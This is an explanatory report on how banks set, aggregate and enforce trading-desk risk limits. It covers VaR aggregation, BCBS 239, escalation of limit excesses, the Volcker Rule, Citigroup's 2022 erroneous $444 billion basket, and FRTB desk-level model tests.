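If each desk has a limit of 300 and each company a limit of 400, both desks comply but the London company does not. If rates rise, London's losses reduce its capital, and New York's gains belong to a different company, which may be unable or unwilling to send the money. Conversely, a desk with a DV01 of 200 in each company exceeds its limit of 300 while both companies are within theirs.

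Desk A can bring London within its limit by transferring a DV01 of 200 from its London book to its New York book, which leaves both desk totals unchanged. If it does this with a swap between the two companies, London's protection depends on New York's ability to pay. The Financial Stability Board therefore wants banks to consider relationships between entities, including arrangements to pool risk.

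The levels of the hierarchy also use different measures. A board may state its appetite as the most the bank should lose in a severe recession, while a division has a VaR limit and a trader has a DV01 limit. Suppose several desks sell options that pay out only in a crash. The desks' one-day VaRs may hardly change, but the bank's loss in the board's scenario grows with each sale. The Financial Stability Board wants banks to stress test the whole institution as well as legal entities and specific risks, because risks in different business lines can compound each other.

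### Late data and BCBS 239

A bank cannot calculate its VaR from its desks' VaRs alone. It also needs the correlations between the desks or, better, their positions. Acerbi and colleagues observe that desks often use separate trading platforms, and firms without a system for calculating firm-wide VaR commonly add up the desks' figures instead. That sum usually overstates the bank's VaR, but in the example of the rare losses it is zero.

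The 2008 financial crisis showed that many banks could not add up their exposures quickly enough. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published principles for collecting and reporting risk data, known by their document number, BCBS 239. Eleven of them apply to banks, and the largest banks had until 2016 to comply.

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports supervisors' latest ratings of 31 of the world's largest banks on each principle, based on data from June 2022. Only two banks complied fully with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from every bank. Ratings had generally improved since 2017, but the averages for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019. The Committee mainly blamed fragmented computer systems, old software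 and manual processes, as well as boards that gave the issue too little attention. It also noted that stricter inspections might partly explain the change in ratings. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while still running multi-year programmes to repair their data.

*After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites a calculation by the accounting firm PwC that the average rating rose by only 0.03 points on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022. It also reports that the European Central Bank has made the subject a supervisory priority for 2025 to 2027. The Basel Committee's January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), gives no new ratings, but it describes unscheduled reports as a significant hurdle for some banks, particularly in a crisis, and notes that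 banks with many subsidiaries may struggle to combine their data. Banks had similar trouble after President Trump announced his tariff plan in April 2025. In Energy Risk's *Tariff turmoil tests limits of market risk playbooks*, Christina Godsk Hansen described requests for faster, more consolidated data and said banks were not used to working that way.

These findings suggest that a bank may be slow to answer an unexpected question, such as how much it would lose if two particular desks stopped offsetting each other. They do not show that banks regularly overlook breaches of their trading limits, because they cover credit and other risks as well as trading, and most banks were at least largely compliant with most principles.

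### Remedies

The safest remedy is to give no diversification credit, so that the desks' limits sum to the bank's. This works whatever the correlations turn out to be, provided the limits use a subadditive measure such as expected shortfall and the bank estimates it correctly. The drawback is the unused capacity that Straßberger described.

A bank can instead keep a reserve at the centre. With a total limit of $100 million, it might set desk limits as if it had only $80 million, which at zero correlation allows $48 million for A and $64 million for B. The bank then stays within its total limit at any correlation up to about 0.59. Until the centre uses the reserve, the desk limits are the same as if the bank had assumed a correlation of about 0.59 from the start. Straßberger's "super trader" could also use central capacity to replace an offset that a desk has removed. When desk A sells its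 bonds, the centre would need to buy similar bonds with a standalone VaR of about $20 million to bring the bank back to its $70 million limit.

Netting rules specify which offsets count. If desks can close their positions but not reverse them, the bank can treat every negative correlation as zero when it sets limits. Then no desk can push the bank over its limit by reducing its positions, as long as the other correlations are no higher than assumed. For A and B, this means a bank limit of $100 million instead of $70 million. The true worst case is only $80 million, but finding it for 70 desks could mean checking every combination of desks at their limits and desks with no positions. A less conservative rule would count A's bonds as an offset only if A agrees not to sell them without the risk function's consent.

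The bank still needs to recalculate its total every day from current positions. The Basel Committee describes one bank that reconciles its central risk data daily with the systems that supply it. Other banks now collect individual transactions rather than totals from their subsidiaries, so they can regroup the same positions by desk, company or trading partner.

Banks also need to revise desk limits as correlations change. In Bräuning and colleagues' data, a desk's limit stayed the same from one month to the next 84% of the time, partly because managers must approve changes. More frequent revisions would follow traders' positions more closely but would also respond to noise, since even when two desks are uncorrelated, a correlation estimated from 250 trading days has a standard error of about 0.06. Between revisions, the bank's daily total may exceed its limit when no desk exceeds its own,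 and someone then needs the authority to order a desk to cut positions that its own limit allows.

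## Who may let a desk exceed its limit?

A bank also needs someone with authority in the more ordinary case where a desk has exceeded its own limit or is about to. The Federal Reserve tells its examiners that limits "need not be absolute", but leaves each bank to decide how large an excess each manager may approve, and for how long.

### Trades and market moves

A trading system can block an order that would breach a hard limit only if it can calculate the relevant quantity before the order goes out. This is easy for a number of shares but difficult for the VaR of a whole desk, so VaR limits depend mostly on people. A trade that breaches a VaR limit usually goes through, and a risk manager finds the breach afterwards.

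Blocking trades cannot prevent a breach that happens without a trade. Desk A has a VaR limit of $60 million and is using $54 million. If it buys bonds that raise its VaR to $63 million, that is an active breach, and the trader could have asked for permission first. If instead market volatility rises by a fifth, the desk's VaR rises to about $65 million without any trade, which is a passive breach. The risk function can also cause a passive breach by lowering a limit or changing the VaR model.

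Many breaches come from both market moves and the desk's own trades, and the risk function can separate the two by recalculating VaR. Say desk A's VaR rises from $54 million on Monday morning to $66 million on Tuesday morning. Risk staff apply Tuesday's market data to Monday morning's positions and get $63 million, so the market added $9 million and Monday's trades added $3 million. The desk would have exceeded its limit even without trading, but its trades made the breach larger.

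### One breach, from detection to expiry

Risk staff find the $66 million in their overnight calculation. They check it before telling anyone, because a wrong price or a trade booked twice can produce a false breach. Then they notify the head of desk A and the bank's head of market risk, who works outside the trading division.

The desk head explains that a pension fund sold her some bonds on Monday. The purchase took her VaR to only about $57 million on Monday's market data, so she didn't need permission. Volatility then rose overnight. She asks for five trading days to sell the bonds to other clients, since selling them all at once would lower the price. The head of market risk agrees to a VaR of up to $66 million for five days, provided the desk does not add to its positions. Her breach is now a temporary excess. If the desk is still above $60 million when the five days end, she has to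 sell or ask someone more senior.

The bank records the amount, the cause, the reasons, the approver, the expiry date and the day the desk returned within its limit. The Federal Reserve accepts oral approval at first, which matters when a client is waiting for a price, but it also wants written approval on file.

### A ladder of authority

The head of market risk could approve this excess because the bank had delegated that much authority to him. The ladder below is an invented example for a desk with a VaR limit of $60 million.

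| Approver | Highest VaR allowed | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Desk head | $60 million | No authority to approve an excess |
| Risk manager for the desk | $63 million | 2 trading days |
| Head of market risk | $69 million | 5 trading days |
| Chief risk officer | $75 million | 20 trading days |
| Board risk committee | Above $75 million, or any excess that takes the bank over its own limit | Until its next meeting |

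A request has to fit both columns, so a VaR of $62 million for three weeks goes to the chief risk officer even though the excess is small. The duration of a renewed excess is counted from the first day of the original one. Otherwise the desk's risk manager could approve the same excess every two days for a year.

The approver also has to check how the increase affects the whole bank's risk. Desk B has a limit of $80 million, the two desks' results are uncorrelated, and the bank's limit is $100 million. If A uses $66 million and B uses its full limit, the bank's VaR is about $104 million. The head of market risk can therefore approve A's request on his own authority only if he lowers B's limit to $75 million for the same five days.

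Neither the Federal Reserve's manual nor the American rule on market-making desks sets amounts or periods for such a ladder. The *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's London broker-dealer describes some of the bank's real rules. They are only partly comparable because they concern the size of orders and quotes, not VaR. In a system that quotes prices for equity derivatives, only a risk and compliance committee could change the maximum size, which resembles the upper rungs of the invented ladder. In the system for share orders, traders could override many warnings themselves, which no rung of the invented ladder allows.

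Citigroup's traders did not follow the committee rule either. Between January 2020 and February 2021 they changed the maximum size about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the committee's approval, which they did not know they needed. A limit that blocks trades gives little protection if traders can raise it themselves, so the system should accept a new limit only from someone with the authority to set it.

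### Cut, allow or raise

On Tuesday morning, the head of market risk could instead have ordered desk A to sell about 9% of its positions, which would have brought its VaR back to $60 million. Or he could have asked for a permanent limit of $72 million. The desk's utilisation would then have fallen from 110% to 92%, and the breach would have disappeared from the bank's reports even though the desk held the same bonds.

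Under a temporary excess, the limit stays at $60 million and the desk appears in every daily report as over its limit. The permission also ends unless somebody renews it, whereas a higher limit continues until somebody lowers it. Some banks temporarily raise the limit itself, as JPMorgan did in January 2012. Anyone who looks only at utilisation will then miss the breach, unless the bank also reports risk against the original limit.

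Cutting the position makes sense if the desk has no good reason to hold it, or if the bank as a whole is close to its limit. The bank can allow a temporary excess if the cause should pass within days, such as when the desk has bought bonds from a client and not yet resold them. A higher limit makes sense if the desk's business has changed for the long term and the bank can fit the increase within its overall limit.

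Higher volatility alone is a poor reason to raise limits. If volatility rises by a fifth in every market, every desk can claim to need a limit a fifth higher. Granting all of these requests would let the bank's VaR rise from $100 million to $120 million with no additional capital, and that decision belongs to the board.

When a bank decides to change a limit, someone also has to update it in the bank's computer systems. In 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found a limit change that its technology staff had still not made six months after the request.

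### What the Volcker Rule requires

The Volcker Rule generally bans American banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading) but exempts activities such as market-making. The market-making exemption is in *§ 44.4 Permitted underwriting and market making-related activities* of the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations. A bank with significant trading assets must set limits for each market-making desk, designed to keep the desk's activities within what clients can reasonably be expected to demand in the near term.

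The bank must have written authorisation procedures for exceeding these limits, including an escalation process for reviewing and approving any trade that would take a desk over its limit. It must also have "demonstrable analysis" of the basis for any temporary or permanent increase in a limit. Someone independent must then review both the analysis and the approval. On the invented ladder, someone other than the head of market risk would have to review his decision.

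If desk A wanted a limit of $72 million, its analysis might show how much clients had sold to it in recent months, how long it took to resell the bonds, and how much VaR it used while holding them. A forecast that bond prices will rise would not help, because it is a reason to speculate and is unrelated to what clients need.

If a bank sets and enforces such limits, its trading is presumed to meet the client-demand requirement. After a breach, the bank keeps this presumption only if it acts as promptly as possible to bring the desk back into compliance and follows its written procedures. The rule sets no deadline in days and does not require the desk to sell. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can overturn the presumption if it concludes that a desk's trading does not reflect client demand.

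Banks must keep records of every limit breach and every limit increase and produce them on request. An earlier proposal would have required banks to report each one promptly, but regulators dropped this requirement from the final rule, according to the legal publisher CCH (2019). The change spares banks from sending routine notices, but a supervisor may not learn of a long series of breaches until it requests the records.

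The rule is a limited model for an approval system because its purpose is to prevent speculation. A desk can have clients for everything it buys and still hold more than its bank can afford to lose. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, notes that the ban also exempts trading in US government bonds. A desk that trades only those bonds therefore need not rely on the market-making exemption or its approval procedures.

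### How far a limit should bend

The case for flexibility is that selling can be very expensive just when a limit requires it. Desk A's VaR of $54 million corresponds to about $4.8 billion of ten-year notes if yields have a daily standard deviation of 6 basis points. If that rises to 9, the desk's VaR becomes $81 million, and it must sell about $1.25 billion of notes to return to its $60 million limit. Selling them today, with few buyers, might cost 0.5% of their value, or about $6 million. Selling a tenth at the end of each day for ten days might cost 0.1%, or a little over $1 million.

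Waiting therefore saves about $5 million, but the notes can lose value in the meantime. At the higher volatility, the gain or loss on the unsold notes over the ten days has a standard deviation of about $18 million. A bank with plenty of capital can reasonably accept that risk, but a bank close to its capacity should probably pay to sell at once. The Federal Reserve says that in a crisis a bank may be able to close positions only at extremely unfavourable prices, but that a bank that holds them for longer also takes more risk than it planned.

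The argument against letting desks exceed their limits is that a limit restrains a trader only if she cannot easily have it raised, as Li and colleagues point out. If risk managers approve every request, she only has to send an email to exceed her limit.

Banks can get most of the benefit of flexibility by treating the two kinds of breach differently. If a market move pushes a desk over its limit (a passive breach), the desk could have several days to reduce its risk, as long as it adds none. To make a trade that would exceed the limit, it would need a specific reason and prior permission. Traders cannot cause a rise in volatility to get a higher limit, so lenience about passive breaches harms their incentives less. It still does some harm, because the head of a desk that always uses 98% of its limit knows that a slight rise in volatility will cause a passive breach.

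A count of excesses would expose that desk. It would also expose a desk that was granted a five-day excess of $6 million in 40 weeks of the year, and so in practice had a $66 million limit that no analysis supported. The Federal Reserve expects senior managers to deal with repeated excesses. A bank could, for example, send the third excess in a quarter to the chief risk officer, whatever its size, and require the desk either to apply for a higher limit or to plan to take less risk.

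It helps if the approver works outside the business, because the desk head's bonus may depend on the decision. But an outsider can also approve requests without much thought. At Citigroup, business managers reviewed the thresholds in their electronic trading systems every year, and a separate risk team was supposed to challenge them. An outside review in 2022 found that there was not always evidence the team had done so, and that the managers' 2021 review had missed an incorrectly recorded threshold.

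A bank can reduce a desk's bonuses for exceeding its limit, even when the excess was approved. In the earlier example, the bank held $2.1 billion of capital for $100 million of VaR and earned 10% on it. At that rate, $6 million of extra VaR costs the bank about $50,000 per trading day, which it could subtract from the profit used to calculate the desk's bonuses. The penalty for an unapproved breach should be heavier, because otherwise traders would have little reason to ask first, and it should not depend on whether the trade made money. The Volcker Rule addresses this only in general terms, requiring that pay arrangements not be designed to reward prohibited proprietary trading.

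### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes an error by a trader at Citigroup in London on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

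The trader checked the total in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader was expecting. A series of controls then checked the order.

| Control | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion or 200 million shares in any one stock | Hard block | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
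| $50 million, or 30% of average daily volume, in any one stock | Warning | Trader overrode it |
| $100 million for the whole basket | Warning | Trader overrode it |
| Final confirmation, showing about $196 billion | Prompt | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Rejection | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Four controls during trading | Suspension | Halted 242 orders worth $163 billion |

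The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which limited the damage. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4% from its previous close. About 14 minutes after placing the order, the trader noticed the mistake in a risk report and cancelled the rest. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

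The warnings shown before the order left the trader's system did not stop any of it. They appeared in a list of 711 messages. The screen showed only 18 at a time, and the trader could override all the soft ones with one click, without scrolling down. The PRA counted 65 messages about hard blocks in the same list. The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom and gave no amount because of the missing price feed. Traders also had some reason to ignore these lists. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader explained that they often received a similar alert because of problems with market data and limit prices.

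The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but they applied to each stock separately and let the rest through. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled every order.

The staff who monitored the algorithm were no more effective than the warnings. The responsible team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

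One of Citigroup's four controls during trading suspended sales of a stock whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the desk in charge of the control raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the May 2022 trade. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders in that trade. An expiry date on the increase would have forced a review two years earlier.

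Hard blocks can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a redundant check in another part of its trading system, and a software bug disabled three other controls at the same time. That May, the system turned one client's order into more than a million orders, at about 600 a second, and the disabled controls raised no alarm.

The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total, after discounts for settling. FStech's *Citigroup fined record £61.6m for trading control failures* reports that a spokesperson attributed the trade to an "individual error". The PRA agreed that a typing mistake was the immediate cause, but put more weight on the bank's controls, which it had repeatedly warned the bank about since 2018.

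Within two weeks of the trade, Citigroup set a $4 billion block on baskets in London, cut the block on a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. A $4 billion block would still allow an order almost 70 times as large as the trader intended. Setting it much lower could obstruct real business, since the client's trade that morning had given the desk an exposure of about $1 billion. The bank could require a second person to approve baskets between the $100 million warning and the $4 billion block, so that someone other than the trader could catch a mistake.

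## Why do regulators treat the trading desk as a unit?

Banks once drew the boundaries between their trading desks wherever it suited them. Two sets of rules written after the 2008 crisis gave those boundaries legal consequences. Under the Volcker Rule, an American bank that relies on the market-making exemption must show, desk by desk, that its trading serves clients. Under the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the Basel Committee's standard for the capital that banks hold against market risk, supervisors decide for each desk whether the bank may calculate that capital with its own model.

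### Market-makers and speculators

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that speculation by banks had played a key role in the crisis. His proposal became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of the period (Allahrakha, Cetina and colleagues, 2019, *The Effects of the Volcker Rule on Corporate Bond Trading*).

The Volcker Rule's ban on proprietary trading is hard to apply to a single trade. A desk that buys $20 million of a company's bonds from a pension fund may be serving a client, expecting the price to rise, or both, and the bank's records look the same in each case. The whole bank is too large a unit, because one desk's speculation can be hard to see among the client business of dozens of others. For a single desk, a supervisor can compare what the traders hold with what their own clients usually buy.

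The original 2013 rule defined a trading desk as the smallest discrete unit of a bank that trades for the bank's trading account. That definition could split a group of traders whom the bank managed together, and regulators replaced it in 2019. A desk is now a unit that the bank has built around a well-defined business strategy and organised so that managers can set and review its limits. Its traders coordinate their trading, share risk measures and limits, report as a unit and book their trades together. A bank subject to the market-risk capital rule can instead use the desks it has set up for that rule.

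The newer definition is closer to how banks work, but a larger desk also makes it easier to pass off speculation as client business. Suppose one group holds $100 million of bonds for clients who buy about $50 million a week, and a neighbouring group holds $100 million of bonds that no client has asked about for months. The second group could not use client demand to justify its bonds if it were a separate desk, but if the two groups count as one desk, their combined $200 million equals four weeks of client purchases, which a supervisor might accept.

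If a bank has at least $20 billion of trading assets and liabilities, not counting US government securities, each of its market-making desks needs four kinds of limit. These cover the amount, types and risks of the positions the desk holds as a market-maker; the instruments it may use to hedge them; its exposure to risk factors such as interest rates; and how long it may hold an instrument. The bank must base all four on expected client demand.

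Before 2019, the bank had to be able to show that the desk's inventory itself stayed within that demand, using past client trades, current holdings and market conditions. The 2019 changes introduced the presumption of compliance for banks that set and enforce suitable limits, so a supervisor who doubts a desk can start with the size of its limit instead of checking each holding.

This saves work for both sides, but the bank proposes the limit, and the median desk's VaR limit is about four times what the desk uses. Desks need some room because client orders come in bursts, and VaR is only one of their limits. Even so, a limit that large is weak evidence of what clients will want.

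### The FR VV-1 report

Every quarter, banks above the $20 billion threshold send regulators daily figures for each trading desk. The Federal Reserve collects these on a form called FR VV-1. The form covers each desk's limits and how much of them it used, its VaR, its profit or loss, the value of its positions and the volume of its transactions. Banks divide profit and loss between positions the desk already held and new ones, and they report trades with customers separately from other trades.

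On one day, the entry for desk A might show a VaR limit of $60 million, VaR of $54 million, a gain of $300,000 on new trades and a loss of $900,000 on older positions. A market-maker earns much of its income from the gap between its buying and selling prices, but its inventory also gains and loses value with the market, so one such day means little. But if the desk made almost all its money on old positions for a year and traded little with customers, a supervisor would have good reason to ask what the positions were for.

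The form gives supervisors data to check whether limits constrain desks. It is less useful for stopping a breach, because a bank may submit the figures months after the day they cover.

### The dispute over market liquidity

Market-makers need inventory so they can sell to clients immediately. Banks therefore argued that the Volcker Rule would make markets less liquid, meaning trading would become slower or more expensive. Other groups told Congress that the rule had not harmed liquidity. Its effect is hard to isolate because new capital rules and stress tests arrived in the same years.

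Allahrakha and colleagues separated the effects with another exemption. A bank that helps a company issue a bond does not have to meet the market-making standard for that bond during its initial sale to investors. This let them compare the same bank's trades with and without the standard, and trades in the same bond by banks and by dealers outside the rule. Their regulatory data identified the dealer in every trade.

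Dealers covered by the rule charged 0.20 to 0.45 percentage points more on bonds they bought and resold within a day. That is $2,000 to $4,500 on a $1 million trade. Their share of trading also fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, apparently because customers moved to non-bank dealers. Those dealers have less support in a crisis because they cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility.

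The same economists found no evidence that the rule had made the banks' corporate bond trading less risky. They measured risk by how much returns on trades varied. Risk appeared to rise for positions held only briefly. For positions held longer, where the rule should matter most, the estimates suggested lower risk but were not statistically significant.

Earlier studies disagree about whether the Volcker rule reduced liquidity. Trebbi and Xiao looked for a date at which liquidity had worsened after the crisis and found none, but their data ended in December 2014, seven months before the rule took full effect, and did not identify individual dealers. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou studied bonds that had just lost their investment-grade rating and found that trading them cost more after the rule than before.

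The evidence that the original rule raised costs is fairly strong for corporate bonds, and the newer study's method is better suited to isolating the rule's effect than a comparison of whole periods. The study does not extend the result to other markets, and it came out before the 2019 changes took effect. The higher charges appeared even on bonds held for less than 15 minutes, which should easily count as market-making. Allahrakha and colleagues suggest that banks were passing on the cost of compliance. If so, the 2019 presumption should have reduced the charges, because desks now have less to prove.

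### The desk in the Basel Framework

Another reason the FRTB needs a definition of a desk is that supervisors approve internal models at that level. Chapter MAR12 of the Basel Framework, *Definition of trading desk*, lets the bank propose its own desks but requires the supervisor to approve them. The bank must write a policy document for each desk. The table applies the main requirements to an invented government bond desk.

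| Subject | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A documented account of how the desk makes money, what it trades, how it hedges and how long it holds positions, with an annual budget | Buys and sells government bonds for clients, hedges with futures, holds most bonds for under two weeks |
| Traders | One head with direct oversight, or two with clearly divided roles or one above the other; a defined specialty for each trader or account | One head and eight traders, each responsible for a range of maturities |
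| Reporting line | A clear line to the bank's senior management | The desk head reports to the head of interest rate trading |
| Pay | A formal policy linked to the desk's stated objectives | Bonuses depend partly on service to clients |
| Risk scope | A stated class of risk and a list of permitted risk factors | Interest rates in three currencies, no company debt |
| Limits | Limits based on the strategy, reviewed by senior management at least once a year, and a mandate for each trader | A DV01 limit for the desk and a smaller one for each trader |

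The bank must also produce a daily limit report covering exposures, breaches and the action it took, and a wider risk report at least weekly. If it trades actively during the day, it must report on intraday limits too. It can divide a desk into subdesks without approval, but these do not count when it calculates capital.

MAR12 specifies who runs a desk more exactly than how much the desk may risk. It gives no formula for the size of a limit and no method for fitting desk limits within the bank's total. It calls for limits in a suitable measure, such as sensitivity to credit spreads for a credit desk, but also allows "just overall notional limits", meaning limits on position size alone. A bank could satisfy that wording with a limit that treats two-year and ten-year bonds alike.

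The Committee drops the organisational requirements for foreign currency and commodity positions that banks hold outside their trading business. For capital purposes, banks assign these positions to a "notional" desk, which needs no traders and can qualify to use an internal model by meeting only the quantitative requirements.

### Backtesting and profit-and-loss attribution

Those requirements include two tests in another chapter of the Basel Framework, MAR32. The tests apply to individual desks because errors in one desk's model can be hard to see in the bank's total.

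Suppose desk A's model calculates a VaR of $40 million when the correct figure is $60 million, and desk B's model correctly calculates $80 million. If the desks' results are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the bank reports a VaR of about $89 million instead of $100 million. The bank then loses more than its reported VaR on about five days a year instead of two or three, which could easily be bad luck, while desk A loses more than its own reported VaR on about 15 days a year.

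In the desk-level backtest, the bank compares each day's result with the desk's one-day VaR at two probabilities, 99% and 97.5%. It uses both the actual result and a hypothetical one, which is what the previous evening's positions would have earned if nobody had traded. A loss larger than VaR on either measure is an exception. The desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, within 12 months.

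These thresholds are lenient. Even at 97.5%, a correct model produces only about six exceptions a year, so it will almost never fail by chance. A model that understates VaR by a quarter would have about ten exceptions a year at 99% if results are normally distributed, and would pass in most years.

Profit-and-loss attribution tests whether the risk model reproduces the desk's daily results. The bank compares the desk's hypothetical result, calculated with the full pricing methods it uses in its accounts, with the risk model's result for the same positions. For example, a risk model might use the average credit spread of an industry instead of each company's own spread. If one company loses a large contract and its bonds fall, the desk's hypothetical loss could be $3 million while the model shows $200,000.

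The bank calculates two statistics from the latest 250 days. For the Spearman correlation, it ranks the days from worst to best by each measure and correlates the ranks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the hypothetical loss exceeds $1 million on 30% of days but the risk model's loss exceeds it on only 15%, the statistic is at least 0.15.

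| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk may use its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | The desk may use its model, but the bank pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

The second statistic is needed because correlation ignores scale. A model that halved every gain and loss would rank the days perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 1, but for normally distributed results its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be about 0.16.

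A desk that fails the backtest or lands in the red zone can continue to trade, but the bank has to calculate the desk's capital with the standardised approach. Regulators set the risk weights in this approach, and it usually requires more capital. *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), by ISDA, a trade association for derivatives dealers and users, estimates the effect of the rules that American regulators proposed in March. Applying the standardised approach to every desk would raise banks' market-risk assets, the base for the capital requirement, by about 89%, compared with about 30% under the mix of models that supervisors currently approve.

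The first total is about 45% larger than the second. If a desk earning $80 million on $800 million of capital needed 45% more capital, its return would fall from 10% to 6.9%. ISDA's numbers deserve some caution because it represents firms that would benefit from a lower requirement. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the same proposal, puts the expected increase in the largest banks' capital requirements for trading-related business at only 9.2%, but that category is broader and includes work such as helping companies issue shares. The ISDA comparison still indicates why a bank would care whether its desks pass.

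### Drawing boundaries to pass

A bank can improve its test results by merging desks, without improving its models. For example, a small credit desk might have daily results with a standard deviation of $2 million and a correlation of 0.6 with its risk model, which puts it in the red zone. A government bond desk might have a standard deviation of $6 million and a correlation of 0.98. If the bank merges the two desks and their daily results are independent, the combined correlation is about 0.94. The merged desk passes, so the bank now uses the poor credit model to calculate capital.

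A bank can also raise a desk's correlation by moving a hedge to another desk. Suppose a corporate bond desk sells government bonds short to remove its interest rate risk. The remaining daily result has a part that the model captures, with a standard deviation of $1 million, and an independent part that it misses, with a standard deviation of $1.2 million. The correlation is 0.64, again in the red zone. If the bank moves the short position to another desk, interest rates add $5 million of volatility to the bond desk's daily result. The model captures this volatility well, so the correlation rises to 0.97, even though the bank's total position has not changed. The test is hardest on well-hedged desks because their results consist largely of what the model misses.

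A desk can also pass by luck. With 250 days of data, a desk whose true correlation is 0.78 has roughly a one in four chance of measuring above 0.80. A bank that tries many groupings on past data will find some that pass only by luck.

MAR12 restricts all of this by setting requirements for what counts as a desk. Each trading account can belong to only one desk, and to form one desk, the credit and government bond traders would need a common strategy, a common risk scope and a head who directly oversees both. Supervisors review desk boundaries when they first approve a model and afterwards, and they can reject desks that are too broad. A trader should normally belong to one desk. A bank may assign a trader to several for sound business reasons, but not solely to improve its chances in the two tests.

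That last prohibition applies only to traders who work across several desks, and a bank that wants to rearrange them can probably find a second purpose for doing so. The supervisor's approval is the stronger protection, if supervisors look closely at changes made after a desk has failed the tests. They could ask the bank to run the tests on the old boundaries for another year and explain any difference in the results.

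The way a bank is organised also limits what it can gain by moving positions between desks. If it moves the corporate bond traders' interest-rate hedge to another desk, their reported profits will swing with interest rates, which would distort their bonuses and use up their limits. If the bank instead managed its traders by one set of desks and reported another, it would struggle to show the supervisor daily limit reports that anyone had acted on.

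### Adoption in December 2026

The Volcker Rule is in force, but most of the desk-level capital tests have not yet taken effect. American banks still calculate market-risk capital under older standards that assess models across the whole firm. According to Simpson Thacher, the March 2026 proposal would make the standardised approach the default and let a desk use internal models only if supervisors approve them for that desk. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the central bank to vote on final rules before the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

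The European Union's new market-risk rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments* explains that it had already postponed them by two years, the longest delay the law allows. On 4 June 2026 it therefore adopted a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to soften the rules instead. The act includes a multiplier to offset higher capital requirements for the banks most affected. A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations to support implementation* (2026) notes that the relief would last until the end of 2029. In August the European Parliament and the Council were still examining the act, according to the European Banking Authority's paper on the 2027 start (EBA, 2026).

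The tests may also change. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that a mid-October workshop discussed changes to profit-and-loss attribution.

In Britain, the Basel 3.1 rules in general start on 1 January 2027, but those for internal models of market risk start on 1 January 2028, according to HM Treasury. Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) explains that banks keep their existing model permissions in the meantime. The PRA proposed the extra year because other countries' timing was uncertain and mainly large international banks use these models. In June 2026 it also proposed extending the monitoring period for profit-and-loss attribution from one year to three, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026).

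Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of internal models, even after these reforms. A desk on the standardised approach does not need to pass either test to keep its capital treatment, but its bank can still use an internal VaR model to set the desk's limits. If the risk managers are right, many desk limits will depend on models that have never had to meet the Basel thresholds.

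## How do desk limits behave in practice?

The FR VV-1 reports, which contain each desk's VaR limit and how much of it the desk uses, are confidential. Outsiders know about them mainly from a few studies by economists with access, most of whom work at the Federal Reserve. Outsiders cannot check the results of these studies.

### How much of a limit desks use

Bräuning and colleagues have the widest sample. Their median desk used about a quarter of its VaR limit, but a tenth of desks used less than 2.3% in a typical month and another tenth used more than 48%. Utilisation was above two-thirds in slightly more than 5% of desk-months (a desk-month is one desk in one month). Li and colleagues found similar utilisation at Treasury desks. The average was 30%, and half of all daily readings fell between 16% and 40%.

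These are end-of-day figures. A desk that buys bonds in the morning and resells them by evening may use much more of its limit at noon than the figures show. Bräuning and colleagues found that desks made most of their profit on positions opened the same day, which suggests they earned it mainly from the gap between buying and selling prices.

### When banks change a limit

Limits change far less often than the risk they apply to. A desk's VaR moved in every month of Bräuning and colleagues' data, but its limit stayed the same in 84% of months, rose in 8% and fell in 8%. Li and colleagues found that a Treasury desk's limit stayed the same on 99.5% of days, which implies no change in about nine months out of ten. Currency desks are similar. *Dealer Risk Limits and Currency Returns* (Barbiero, Bräuning and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,071 limit changes at 167 desks, or about one for every hundred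 days a desk was in the sample. The changes could be large, averaging more than 50% in some months.

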